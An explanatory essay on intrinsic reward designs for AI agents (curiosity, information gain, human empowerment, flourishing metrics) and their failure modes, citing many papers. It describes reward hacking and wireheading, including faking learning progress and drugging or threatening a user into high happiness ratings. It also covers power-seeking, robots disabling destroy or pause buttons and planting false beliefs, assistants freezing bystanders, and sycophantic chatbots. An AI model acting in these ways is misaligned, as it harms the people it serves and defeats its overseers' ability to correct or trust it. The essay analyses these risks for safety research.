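An agent can be rewarded for novelty. For example, it could receive 1/√N for its Nth visit to a place, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. It can also be rewarded for prediction error, the difference between what it expected to see and what it saw. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 form of artificial curiosity used prediction error directly. This quickly caused problems in random environments. Schmidhuber, and later Frédéric Kaplan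 and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning a decrease in prediction error over time.

An agent can learn a lot when its only reward is prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way, and the agents learned to play many Atari video games. When these agents controlled both sides in Pong, they learned to keep rallies going.

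Burda and colleagues then put a "noisy TV" in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The TV drastically slowed learning, though agents sometimes reached the real reward consistently if the experiment ran long enough. An agent can't predict random pictures, so its prediction error stays high even if it has a perfect model of the maze. The researchers add that a world without randomness can have the same effect if part of it is hidden or if the agent's model is too simple to capture it.

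*Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which proposes a reward for improvement in prediction, uses a test environment where the difference between rewarding prediction error and rewarding learning progress is easy to calculate. Half of a 30-by-30 grid always looks the same. In the other half, each visit shows 200 new pixels, each black or white at random. The best guess for every pixel is halfway between the two, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. A reward for prediction error therefore gives the agent about 7.07 on every visit to the noisy half. A reward for learning progress gives it nothing there once it has settled on that guess. If the error in a learnable square falls from 7.07 to 0, the reward for learning progress totals 7.07 and then stops.

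Lidayan and colleagues describe watching the television as reward hacking. They suggest another remedy, which is to use the prediction error as the potential in a shaping bonus. The agent then gains reward when it turns to the television and loses reward when it looks away. With γ = 0.99, each extra step in front of a screen with a constant error of 7.07 gives it a bonus of about −0.07.

### Progress without learning

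An agent could fake learning progress by forgetting. Suppose it learns to predict square A, then moves to square B, and training on B overwrites what its network learned about A, as often happens in neural networks. If the program measures the error only on the agent's current square, just before and just after each update, it records the improvement at B but misses the loss at A. The agent can then return to A, relearn it and receive the same reward again. It could farm reward indefinitely by alternating between the two squares.

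This danger follows from the reward rule, but the noisy-television experiments did not test for it.

Schmidhuber's later idea of compression progress is a way to prevent it. The program runs the old model and the updated model on everything the agent has observed so far, and rewards the agent if the new one describes that history more briefly. The agent then loses as much reward by forgetting A as it gains by relearning it. But the program has to store the whole history and go through it again at each update.

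Comparing errors across places would create another loophole. An agent that walked from a noisy square to a familiar one would appear to improve by 7.07, though it had learned nothing on the way.

Information gain has a version of this problem too, because entropy measures how certain an agent is, not whether it is right. If the agent could edit its beliefs and become sure that the coin shows heads, it would receive a reward of 1 bit without looking under the cup. The theory rules this out by assuming that beliefs change only through correct reasoning from observations, but a designer who calculates the reward from the confidence a network outputs can't assume that.

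### The alarm that may never ring

A reward can also steer an agent away from information even when the agent doesn't cheat. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it has to commit itself for good to either *inspection* or *play*. If it picks inspection, it finds out at once whether the alarm is ever going to sound, but the display stays dark from then on. If it picks play, it gets a working display of digits and colours, which depend on both its button presses and chance, by a rule it already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

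Viteri and colleagues compare the modes by asking whether the record from one would let somebody simulate the record from the other. By this test, inspection is strictly more informative than play. Inspection reveals the rule, which somebody can then follow to generate the missing display. Play doesn't let them reliably reproduce the inspection result, because an alarm that has been silent so far might ring later or never ring.

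Several common rewards lead the agent to choose play anyway. A count-based novelty bonus does so in any run of 64 steps or more, because the active display shows a greater variety of symbols. Rewards for improbable observations do so at every discount factor below 1. A reward for control over future observations does too, because the buttons affect only an active display.

Information gain passes this test in almost every form. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to silence forever, 1/4 to an alarm at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second and so on, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. Inspection resolves 1 bit immediately, so an agent with a discount factor below 1, or with limited time to learn, inspects. An agent that sums its gains over an infinite future without discounting is indifferent, because listening forever without inspecting also yields 2 bits on average.

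The exact formula matters more in a second example. One action reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. Suppose the designer instead rewards the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Revealing all four bits at once moves one of 16 hypotheses from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 to 0, for a total change of 1.875. Revealing a single bit doubles the probability of half the remaining hypotheses and eliminates the rest, for a change of 1 each time and 3 in total. This reward favours the second action, which teaches the agent less, because it changes the agent's beliefs more often.

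Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always rewards a strict improvement in exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general method can calculate it. They analyze the best policy under each reward in environments designed to reveal differences between the rewards, so their results don't show how often trained agents miss information in practice.

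### Knowledge that nobody needs

A large enough reward for information would get the idle delivery robot out of its depot. But the robot would map the streets instead of delivering parcels, and it would have little reason to repeat a route it already knew. Some of what it tried could also be dangerous.

Another objection to information gain, made in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), is that it rewards a reduction in uncertainty whether or not what the agent learns affects any goal it could achieve. For a medical robot, learning how a coin landed and learning whether a patient is allergic to penicillin might each be worth 1 bit.

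Designers usually deal with this by adding curiosity to a task reward. BayesExp, an agent Aslanides also describes, pursues its task until the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold. It then explores for a while before returning to the task. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never stops exploring permanently. In such a design, learning serves the task reward, and the agent keeps any motive to tamper with that reward.

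### Would a curious AI preserve humanity?

Some people hope curiosity could make even a very powerful AI safe. Elon Musk argued in 2023, while starting the AI company xAI, that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. Nobody has built an AI that could test this, but the reward rules already show where the argument is weak.

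An agent rewarded for information gain would earn reward from people only while it could still learn from them. Information gain falls to zero as the agent learns to predict something, and any truly random part of human behaviour earns nothing because it is noise. An AI that sought prediction error would value that randomness, but a television showing static would supply more of it for less energy.

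People would also have to be a better source of information than whatever else the AI could do with the same resources. If a city's energy supply could power experiments that yielded slightly more information than the city's inhabitants, the AI would choose the experiments. It also might not need many people. If each tenfold increase in population gave the AI the same amount of additional information, 80,000 people would yield about half as much as 8 billion, with one hundred-thousandth of the people to support.

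Even if an AI rewarded for learning kept everyone alive, it would have no reason to treat them well. It could learn a lot from how people behave in a famine, or from raising children in isolation, and the suffering would not reduce its reward. Ethics committees have to forbid many informative experiments on people because curiosity alone wouldn't rule them out.

The argument is more convincing as a reason for an AI to delay destroying people. Human societies keep producing new languages, inventions and ideas, and extinction is irreversible, so an AI that still had much to learn from people would lose by destroying them early. But this reason weakens as the AI's knowledge grows, and it disappears if the AI could learn as much from detailed records or simulations. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent also has a motive to stop others from changing its program. People who might switch such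 an agent off would threaten its future learning, however much it could learn from them.

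## Rewarding an agent for widening people's options

An AI that values people only as a source of knowledge can treat them cruelly and still earn its reward. An AI rewarded for widening people's options would at least have to leave them able to act. Researchers usually measure those options with empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates their definition as the most information that a series of actions can carry about the observation that follows.

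### Options in bits

Let A be the series of actions and S the state that results. Then

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here H is entropy, as in information gain, so the difference is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. This difference depends on how often the person takes each action, so empowerment is defined as its largest value over all possible mixtures of actions. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, points out that an agent seeking empowerment doesn't act according to the mixture that gives this largest value.

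If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the person can bring about. Someone who can reach 4 rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant unlocks a door and she can then reach 16 rooms, she has 4 bits.

Options count only if a person's actions control them. A lift that stops at a random one of 16 floors, whichever button she presses, gives her 0 bits. A two-floor lift that takes her to the chosen floor 90 per cent of the time gives her about 0.53 bits.

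Her empowerment doesn't depend on what she does with her options. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not actual reward. With 16 rooms open to her, she has 4 bits of empowerment even if she never leaves her chair.

### The AI's empowerment and the person's

An AI that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to acquire keys, money and computers, and to keep people away from its off switch, because each increases the number of states it can bring about. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

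Such an AI could also wirehead. The original definition of empowerment refers to what the agent observes, so an agent with Ring and Orseau's delusion box could use it to choose which of a million pictures to see. It would then have about 20 bits of empowerment, however little it could change outside the box.

Researchers who want a helpful AI therefore reward it for a person's empowerment. Suppose the assistant's reward at each step is the person's empowerment, measured in bits. The assistant earns 2 per step while her door is locked and 4 per step once it is open, so it earns less by staying idle. If the reward is instead the rise in her empowerment, an idle assistant earns nothing, and opening the door earns 2 once. In an endless task with discounting, both rewards rank the assistant's plans in the same order. The same holds for any other quantity when its level or its rise is rewarded.

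The assistant also can't score well just by making her content. If it drugs her or shuts her in a comfortable room, her actions affect very little and her empowerment falls, even if she says she is delighted. But the measure has to count her effects on the world, not on what she sees. Otherwise a prisoner with a video game that can show a million different screens could also have about 20 bits of empowerment.

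### Helping without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) believe they were the first to use this idea successfully with real users. They added a multiple of the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward, aiming to help people whose goals the assistant didn't know.

Their first test used a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. She was trying to walk to a goal square, and the assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 series of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Du and colleagues compared it with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

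| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the real goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When goal inference failed, the assistant put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clue about the goal, so neither made further progress. Maximising empowerment avoided this deadlock, but the person took longer to reach the goal than when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals.

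In the second test, people steered a spacecraft to a landing site in the video game Lunar Lander. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the variance of the craft's final states in simulated runs. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people succeeded more often. The method could not beat an assistant that knew the landing site.

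*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced empowerment with effective empowerment, which uses the actions the person is likely to take instead of the best possible mixture of actions. If she visits only 2 of her 16 rooms, equally often, her effective empowerment is 1 bit instead of 4. This is meant to help people reach the states they want, not every possible state. Agents trained this way could assist in the cooking game Overcooked and in harder versions of the block puzzle.

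Effective empowerment also has a drawback, because someone who always goes to the same room has 0 bits of it, even if all the other doors are open. An assistant rewarded for increasing it could therefore earn more by disrupting that person's habits than by opening another door.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They reason that typing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that text for her and stop when she reaches a real decision.

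To train it, they take a program, cut it at a random point and have a language model estimate how probable the rest of the text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. Suppose the next four fragments have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write two fragments and then stop.

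A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training programs while attempting 4,138 competition problems. The same model played the programmer in a test on 554 other problems. The new assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning.

In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One used the new method, and the other was the untrained model with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens, or fragments of text. The results were:

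| Measure | New method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. They measure how people liked and used the suggestions, not whether people solved more problems. The new assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. A comparison with an equally brief assistant that stopped at arbitrary points would test whether this explains the results.

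The link to empowerment is also loose, because unpredictability sets only an upper limit on how much a choice affects the program. A variable's name can be hard to predict without affecting what the program does, yet the assistant would leave that choice to the programmer.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two simulated people walked towards goals that moved to a new square when reached. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way.

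The researchers trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to pursue the user's inferred goal. They then measured the bystander's empowerment and compared it with the value under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant, out of 100 for each set of abilities:

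| What the assistant can do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked a passage or stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. The goal-inferring assistants froze it far more often, perhaps because its movements made the user's goal harder to infer. The empowerment assistants may have had no reason to freeze it, because their calculation already assumed that it moved at random.

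These figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In some layouts, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user had nothing to gain from that corner. A random assistant sometimes moved the box by accident. Yang and colleagues count the difference as disempowerment, although the trained assistant only failed to help the bystander.

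They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

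### Adding up everyone's power

A plain sum has another fault, since a large gain for one person can hide the loss of another's last option. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a different total. They count goals a person could achieve instead of states she could reach. If p is the probability that she would achieve a particular goal if she pursued it, her power in bits is

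W = log₂ Σ p^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals, and the robot doesn't try to find out which one she has. A ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, two goals she can achieve for certain give her 1 bit, but four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give her 0. The robot's reward at each step is

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

where the sum runs over people. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so the sum for two people with 1 bit each is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one of them has 0 bits and the other 20, it is about 1.000001, and the robot's reward is slightly lower although the total number of bits has risen from 2 to 20. Setting η above 1 also discourages the robot from trading people's power now against their power later.

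This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one person with no choice and gives the other two five options each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and the robot's reward rises. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves that gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 people with 1 bit each cannot make up for taking another person's last bit. Protecting that person against gains for a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

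The 2025 proposal included one experiment, in which a robot and a simulated person shared a small grid, with the person behind a locked door that only the robot could open. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because only one person was present, the experiment didn't test how the robot would divide power between people. The 2026 paper derives a revised formula from a list of axioms and leaves further tests to later work.

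Both papers also work out what such a robot would probably do in simple situations. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs made them better able to achieve their goals. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power by the robot's measure. But disabling the destroy button would remove an option that matters to anyone who wants to get rid of the robot.

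### Options that people can't use or don't want

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct a case in which a robot that maximises a person's empowerment leaves her unable to achieve anything she wants. She has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give her a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals, or it can make the goals achievable and disable the board.

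With the board, she can flip any one switch or none at each step, so she can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, she can achieve one of four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the board. Adding switches increases the difference without limit, so runaway growth is a danger here too.

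Counting achievable goals reverses the ranking in this example, but someone has to list the goals. If the list includes a goal for every position of the switches, the useless board scores well again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could game the choice of goals, a failure they leave to a companion paper. People may have options they value and still not have a good life, which is one reason to consider flourishing as a richer target.

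A person can also have an option without being able to use it. If someone secretly rearranges a typist's keyboard, each key still has its own effect, so her empowerment stays the same even though she can no longer write. Du and colleagues give the simpler example of a door too small for the person to pass through. An assistant that misjudges the person's size would open the door and count the room behind it as an option.

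Heitzig and Potham try to avoid this by modelling people's mistakes. In one example, a person picks the item she wants from a menu of k items with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. They calculate that the robot will offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, it offers 19, and she gets the one she wants about 53 per cent of the time. With a menu of two, she would succeed 95 per cent of the time. If the robot has overestimated β and it is really 2, her success rate with 19 items drops to 29 per cent. A higher ζ would shorten the menu, but the robot would still depend on its estimate of β.

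People also give up options when they choose. Suppose someone choosing among 16 careers has 4 bits of empowerment until she commits to one and 1 bit afterwards. An assistant rewarded for her empowerment at every step gets 3 more units of reward per step while she is undecided, so it has a reason to keep her from deciding.

Heitzig and Potham's robot has a weaker version of this motive. It delays irreversible actions by asking for confirmation, but it eventually obeys, because a goal that a person can never achieve adds nothing to her power. In an example where people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, asking once raises the discounted chance that the person gets what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly. However, the robot considers only her present power. One that gave more weight to her later power would ask more often.

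### Tampering with the estimate

No agent in the assistance experiments could alter its own reward signal. The agents could move blocks, steer a craft, cook, use a key or freeze a bystander, while a program they couldn't reach calculated the reward. The coding assistant learned by imitating fixed text, so it had no reward signal to alter. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that rewarding human empowerment prevents wireheading. There is little reason to expect it to, because an assistant could overwrite the register that holds the measure of a person's empowerment, just as the cleaning robot could overwrite its own register.

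The agent could also mislead the program that makes the estimate, for example by feeding it a map with rooms that don't exist. Estimates that take little compute create further loopholes, which an agent can exploit without tampering. Du and colleagues' measure for the lunar lander rewards variety in the final states and assumes that chance adds little to it. By that measure, a lift that stops at random floors could score as well as one that stops where its passengers ask.

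Judging plans by the current reward rule works as a defence here too, provided the robot's model of the world is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of how people behave, and call for independent attempts to break the whole design.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using one of their measures only for monitoring, not for training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The measure gives a lower limit on how much people's actions reveal about the goals they pursue, and an auditor could calculate it from records of their interactions with an AI.

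## Human flourishing as a target for training

Some researchers would reward an AI for how well people are living, not only for the options people have. The designer then needs a way to measure that, and the easiest is to ask people how happy they are.

### When the measuring instrument is a person

Suppose an AI helps one user, who rates her happiness from 0 to 10 every evening, and its reward is her rating. She starts the year at 6. If the AI helps her find better work and make friends, her rating might climb steadily to 8, for a total of about 2,555 over the year. If the AI instead gave her a drug that kept her at 10 from the first evening, the total would be 3,650. It would get the same total by threatening her into reporting 10 every evening, or by entering the 10s itself.

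An AI that invents a person's ratings of how she feels, or extorts them from her, is tampering with its reward. Drugging her to raise the ratings is a harder case because she does feel wonderful, so the ratings are true. It counts as wireheading only if the designers wanted the ratings to show that her life was going well, not just that she felt pleasure.

*Happiness*, a chapter in the AI Safety Book textbook, warns that a powerful AI tasked with increasing happiness might directly stimulate everyone's brain to produce pleasure. A seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each, and this stimulation could make every one of them more pleasant.

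Judging plans by the current reward rule doesn't prevent the drugging, because the drug doesn't change the rule, and each drugged evening scores a 10 under it. A reward based on the AI's beliefs about her mood would remove the motive for threats and invented ratings, but not the motive for drugging her, because the AI would correctly believe that she was happy. To remove that motive, the designers have to change what they reward.

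Designers could also add an "artificial conscience", a filter that lowers the estimated value of any action whose well-being score falls below a threshold. AI Safety Book describes a language model that learned from human ratings to score written scenarios in this way. In a version of the trolley problem, the model gave −4.6 to pulling a lever so that a runaway train hits one person, and −7.9 to letting it hit three. Such a filter might have stopped Amazon's Alexa from suggesting that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. But a threshold for misery won't catch a life that is pleasant but empty unless the raters gave such lives low scores.

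### Pleasure and the good life

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank isn't brave, kind or clever.

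The machine separates the main theories of what makes a life go well. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, sort these theories into four families:

| Theory | A life goes well if the person | Would the machine provide this? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | feels pleasure and avoids pain | Yes |
| Conative | gets what she wants | Only if she wants experiences and not real events |
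| Objective list | has goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, whether or not she wants them | Pleasure, but few of the others |
| Perfectionist | develops and uses her human capacities well | Hardly at all |

An AI with a hedonic target would have a reason to build the experience machine and put everyone in it. An AI that aimed to satisfy desires might instead change people's desires to make them easier to satisfy. If a user wants to become a surgeon, persuading her to want an easy afternoon takes much less effort than helping her through medical school. Neither strategy would be rewarded under theories that include agency and achievement in a person's good, so these theories are more promising targets than pleasure alone. Perfectionist theories are also the closest to the idea of growth, since they include the development of a person's abilities in her good.

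Nozick's experience machine doesn't prove that pleasure is the wrong target. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Many said they would stay, so people's usual refusal to enter may partly reflect attachment to the life they already have.

Lists of goods have difficulties too. AI Safety Book suggests including autonomy, so that an AI could rarely claim to have improved someone's life by imposing an experience on her. But if nothing counts as good for her unless it also respects her autonomy and her happiness, those two goods may account for everything that is good for her. A longer list also requires more measurements, and an AI that can act on people can falsify any of them.

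### A floor without a ceiling

Laukkonen and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, don't choose between the four families. They argue that AI safety work has supplied a "floor without ceiling". Safety rules define what a model must not do but don't define excellent behaviour. For example, a tutoring program could obey every rule against dangerous content and still write all its pupils' essays for them.

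This description fits a safety-only objective better than it fits current practice, since developers already reward helpfulness, partly to stop needless refusals. The criticism of rewarding helpfulness is stronger, because ratings record what people like at the time. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

Positive Alignment borrows from the mathematics of changing systems the idea of an attractor, a state or pattern of behaviour that a system moves towards from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. The paper compares harmful behaviours to bad valleys and safety rules to hills that keep the model out of them. The wide plain between the hills is behaviour that is safe but has no particular aim. The paper proposes adding good valleys, so that a model drawn towards people's flourishing would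 also move away from faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

The picture is useful, but it isn't a model of training, because it has no equation for how the system moves and nobody has measured how deep the valleys are. If users reward flattery more than honest help, the valley of sycophancy is the deeper of the two, and adding another valley elsewhere may not get the model out of it.

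Laukkonen and colleagues propose that developers work toward human flourishing at every stage of AI development. Developers would start by writing tests of flourishing, then add more examples of wise and considerate conversation to the training text, and check the model's moral reasoning and cultural knowledge early in training, before its habits become hard to change. In later training they would use separate rewards for traits such as honesty, along with records of long relationships between people and AIs. A finished assistant would remember a user's long-term projects and put them ahead of the user's impulses. Developers would also reward groups of AI agents for cooperating as well as for completing tasks.

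Under one proposed measure, which is close to a growth reward, an assistant succeeds if the user completes her task and also becomes more able to do it alone. A designer could test this by taking the assistant away a month later. Suppose a student could solve 4 problems in 10 before she used the assistant. If she can now solve 7 without it, the assistant has taught her something. If she solved all 10 with its help but still solves only 4 without it, she has become dependent on it.

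However, they refuse to turn flourishing into a single reward signal. People disagree about what a good life is, its parts conflict, and people and their circumstances change. They argue that a fixed reward function resembles a contract meant to cover every possible situation. They would let communities write and revise their own goals for models.

Using several reward signals moves the problem of combining values but doesn't solve it. Suppose a change to a model makes its replies more honest and less comforting. Training has to make such replies either more or less likely, so somebody must decide how to weigh honesty against comfort, even if the answer varies between users. Separate signals make that decision easier to see and revise than a single unexplained score would.

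Positive Alignment is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own on wireheading, inaction or societal stagnation. It claims that systems which acknowledge uncertainty are less vulnerable to reward hacking, citing earlier work by some of the same researchers, but does not test the claim itself. A model that acknowledges uncertainty could still learn to raise a flourishing score by a shortcut if training rewarded the shortcut.

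### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, do write flourishing as a formula. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and would measure each with surveys and with records such as sickness absence or air quality. Total flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six, with weights that reflect a society's priorities. They propose that an AI should pursue

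R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is the kind of quantity AI systems pursue today, such as profit or engagement, and α and β set how much each part counts. As machines make goods abundant, β would approach 1.

With α and β both at 0.5, a product that raises Π by 20 and lowers F by 10 raises R by 5. An AI can therefore increase its reward by raising profit while reducing people's well-being. A higher β makes this less rewarding, but F is itself a sum, so the AI could still improve one part of people's lives while making another worse.

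Ruan and colleagues also define Return on Flourishing, by analogy with return on investment:

RoF = (F(t+1) − F(t)) / C(t)

C is the cost of whatever a company or government did to bring about the change. Unlike R, which rewards a level, this ratio rewards growth. It is meant for judging projects and would make a poor reward signal. Suppose an AI raises F by 10 when changes cost 1, then lets it fall by 10 when they cost 10. The returns are 10 and −1, which total 9, although people are no better off than at the start. The ratio also favours small, cheap projects. A gain of 2 at a cost of 1 has a return of 2, while a gain of 150 at a cost of 100 has a return of only 1.5.

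Another problem is that the formula compares F with its previous level, although they say an evaluation should compare a project with what would have happened without it. If F would have risen by 3 without the AI but rises by only 2 with it, the formula gives a positive return for a project that did harm.

### What an average hides

Ruan and colleagues know that a total can conceal a loss. Two dimensions are enough to show how. Suppose an AI health coach fills a user's evenings with exercise and meal planning, so that her health improves while she loses touch with her friends:

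| | Health | Relationships | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 40 |

The average rises by 5, so an AI that maximises the average has done well by that measure. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores, doesn't change. Only the minimum, which falls by 20, shows the loss.

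A minimum rule can bring back inaction. If the user has an incurable illness that holds her health at 20, the AI gets no reward for helping with her friendships, her work or anything else, so doing nothing is as good as any other policy. The rule also needs scores that mean the same thing in every dimension, or the AI will work on whichever one the survey scores most harshly.

Ruan and colleagues use thresholds alongside the total. They would normally expand an AI project only if it meets all of these conditions:

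- Its total return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below an agreed level.
- No group of people that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and periods.
- No feasible alternative does better.

In one example, an imaginary company brings in AI. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Although the project would pass an ordinary business case, these conditions would require the company to redesign it, perhaps by retraining workers or giving them a share of the gains.

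People check the conditions before they expand a project. The conditions don't appear in the formula for R, so an AI trained on R alone would still make the trades they forbid. Ruan and colleagues say that Return on Flourishing is not "a ready-made universal reward function", since nobody has calibrated the weights or tried the framework in the field. They also write that flourishing should go directly into the objective functions of AI systems. The two statements are compatible only if the formula is a distant aim and people keep the power to reject its results, and even then the checks depend on honest measurements.

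### Testing answers for flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, money and faith. Some questions had a correct answer, including those taken from professional licensing exams. Others described a realistic situation and asked for open-ended advice. Other language models, acting as experts in each area, graded that advice.

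The graders judged each answer on more than its own subject, so advice about money, for instance, could lose marks for its effect on character or meaning. The final score was a geometric mean, so high scores in some areas could not make up for a very low score in another. In these tests, published in July 2025, the best models scored 72 out of 100, and none reached an acceptable level in every area. They did worst on faith, character and meaning. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores do not describe today's systems.

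The choice of areas affects the result. Gloo, the company that directed the research, and the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, helped shape the list. Tyler VanderWeele, the Harvard researcher whose work supplies most of the other areas, treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main parts. A low score for faith may therefore reflect a disagreement about what belongs in a good life as much as a weakness in a model.

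The benchmark measures the quality of answers, not what happens to people who follow them. It doesn't test whether a model refers people to a human expert when it should. Hilliard and colleagues also acknowledge that its areas may not suit every culture. The benchmark doesn't cover training either. If a developer used the graders' scores as a reward, a model might learn to get higher scores without giving better advice.

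### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Experiments with users come closer to measuring how people's lives go. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of chatbots that agree with their users. In the longest, 1,364 people in the United States either used no study chatbot or discussed personal matters with one of three chatbots every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed their views, the neutral one gave several perspectives, and the challenging one offered counterarguments.

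Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one felt better after their conversations, felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. By the end of the study, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The difference seems to come from how people compared with the chatbot. The neutral group felt more understood by people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13. In a separate study, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

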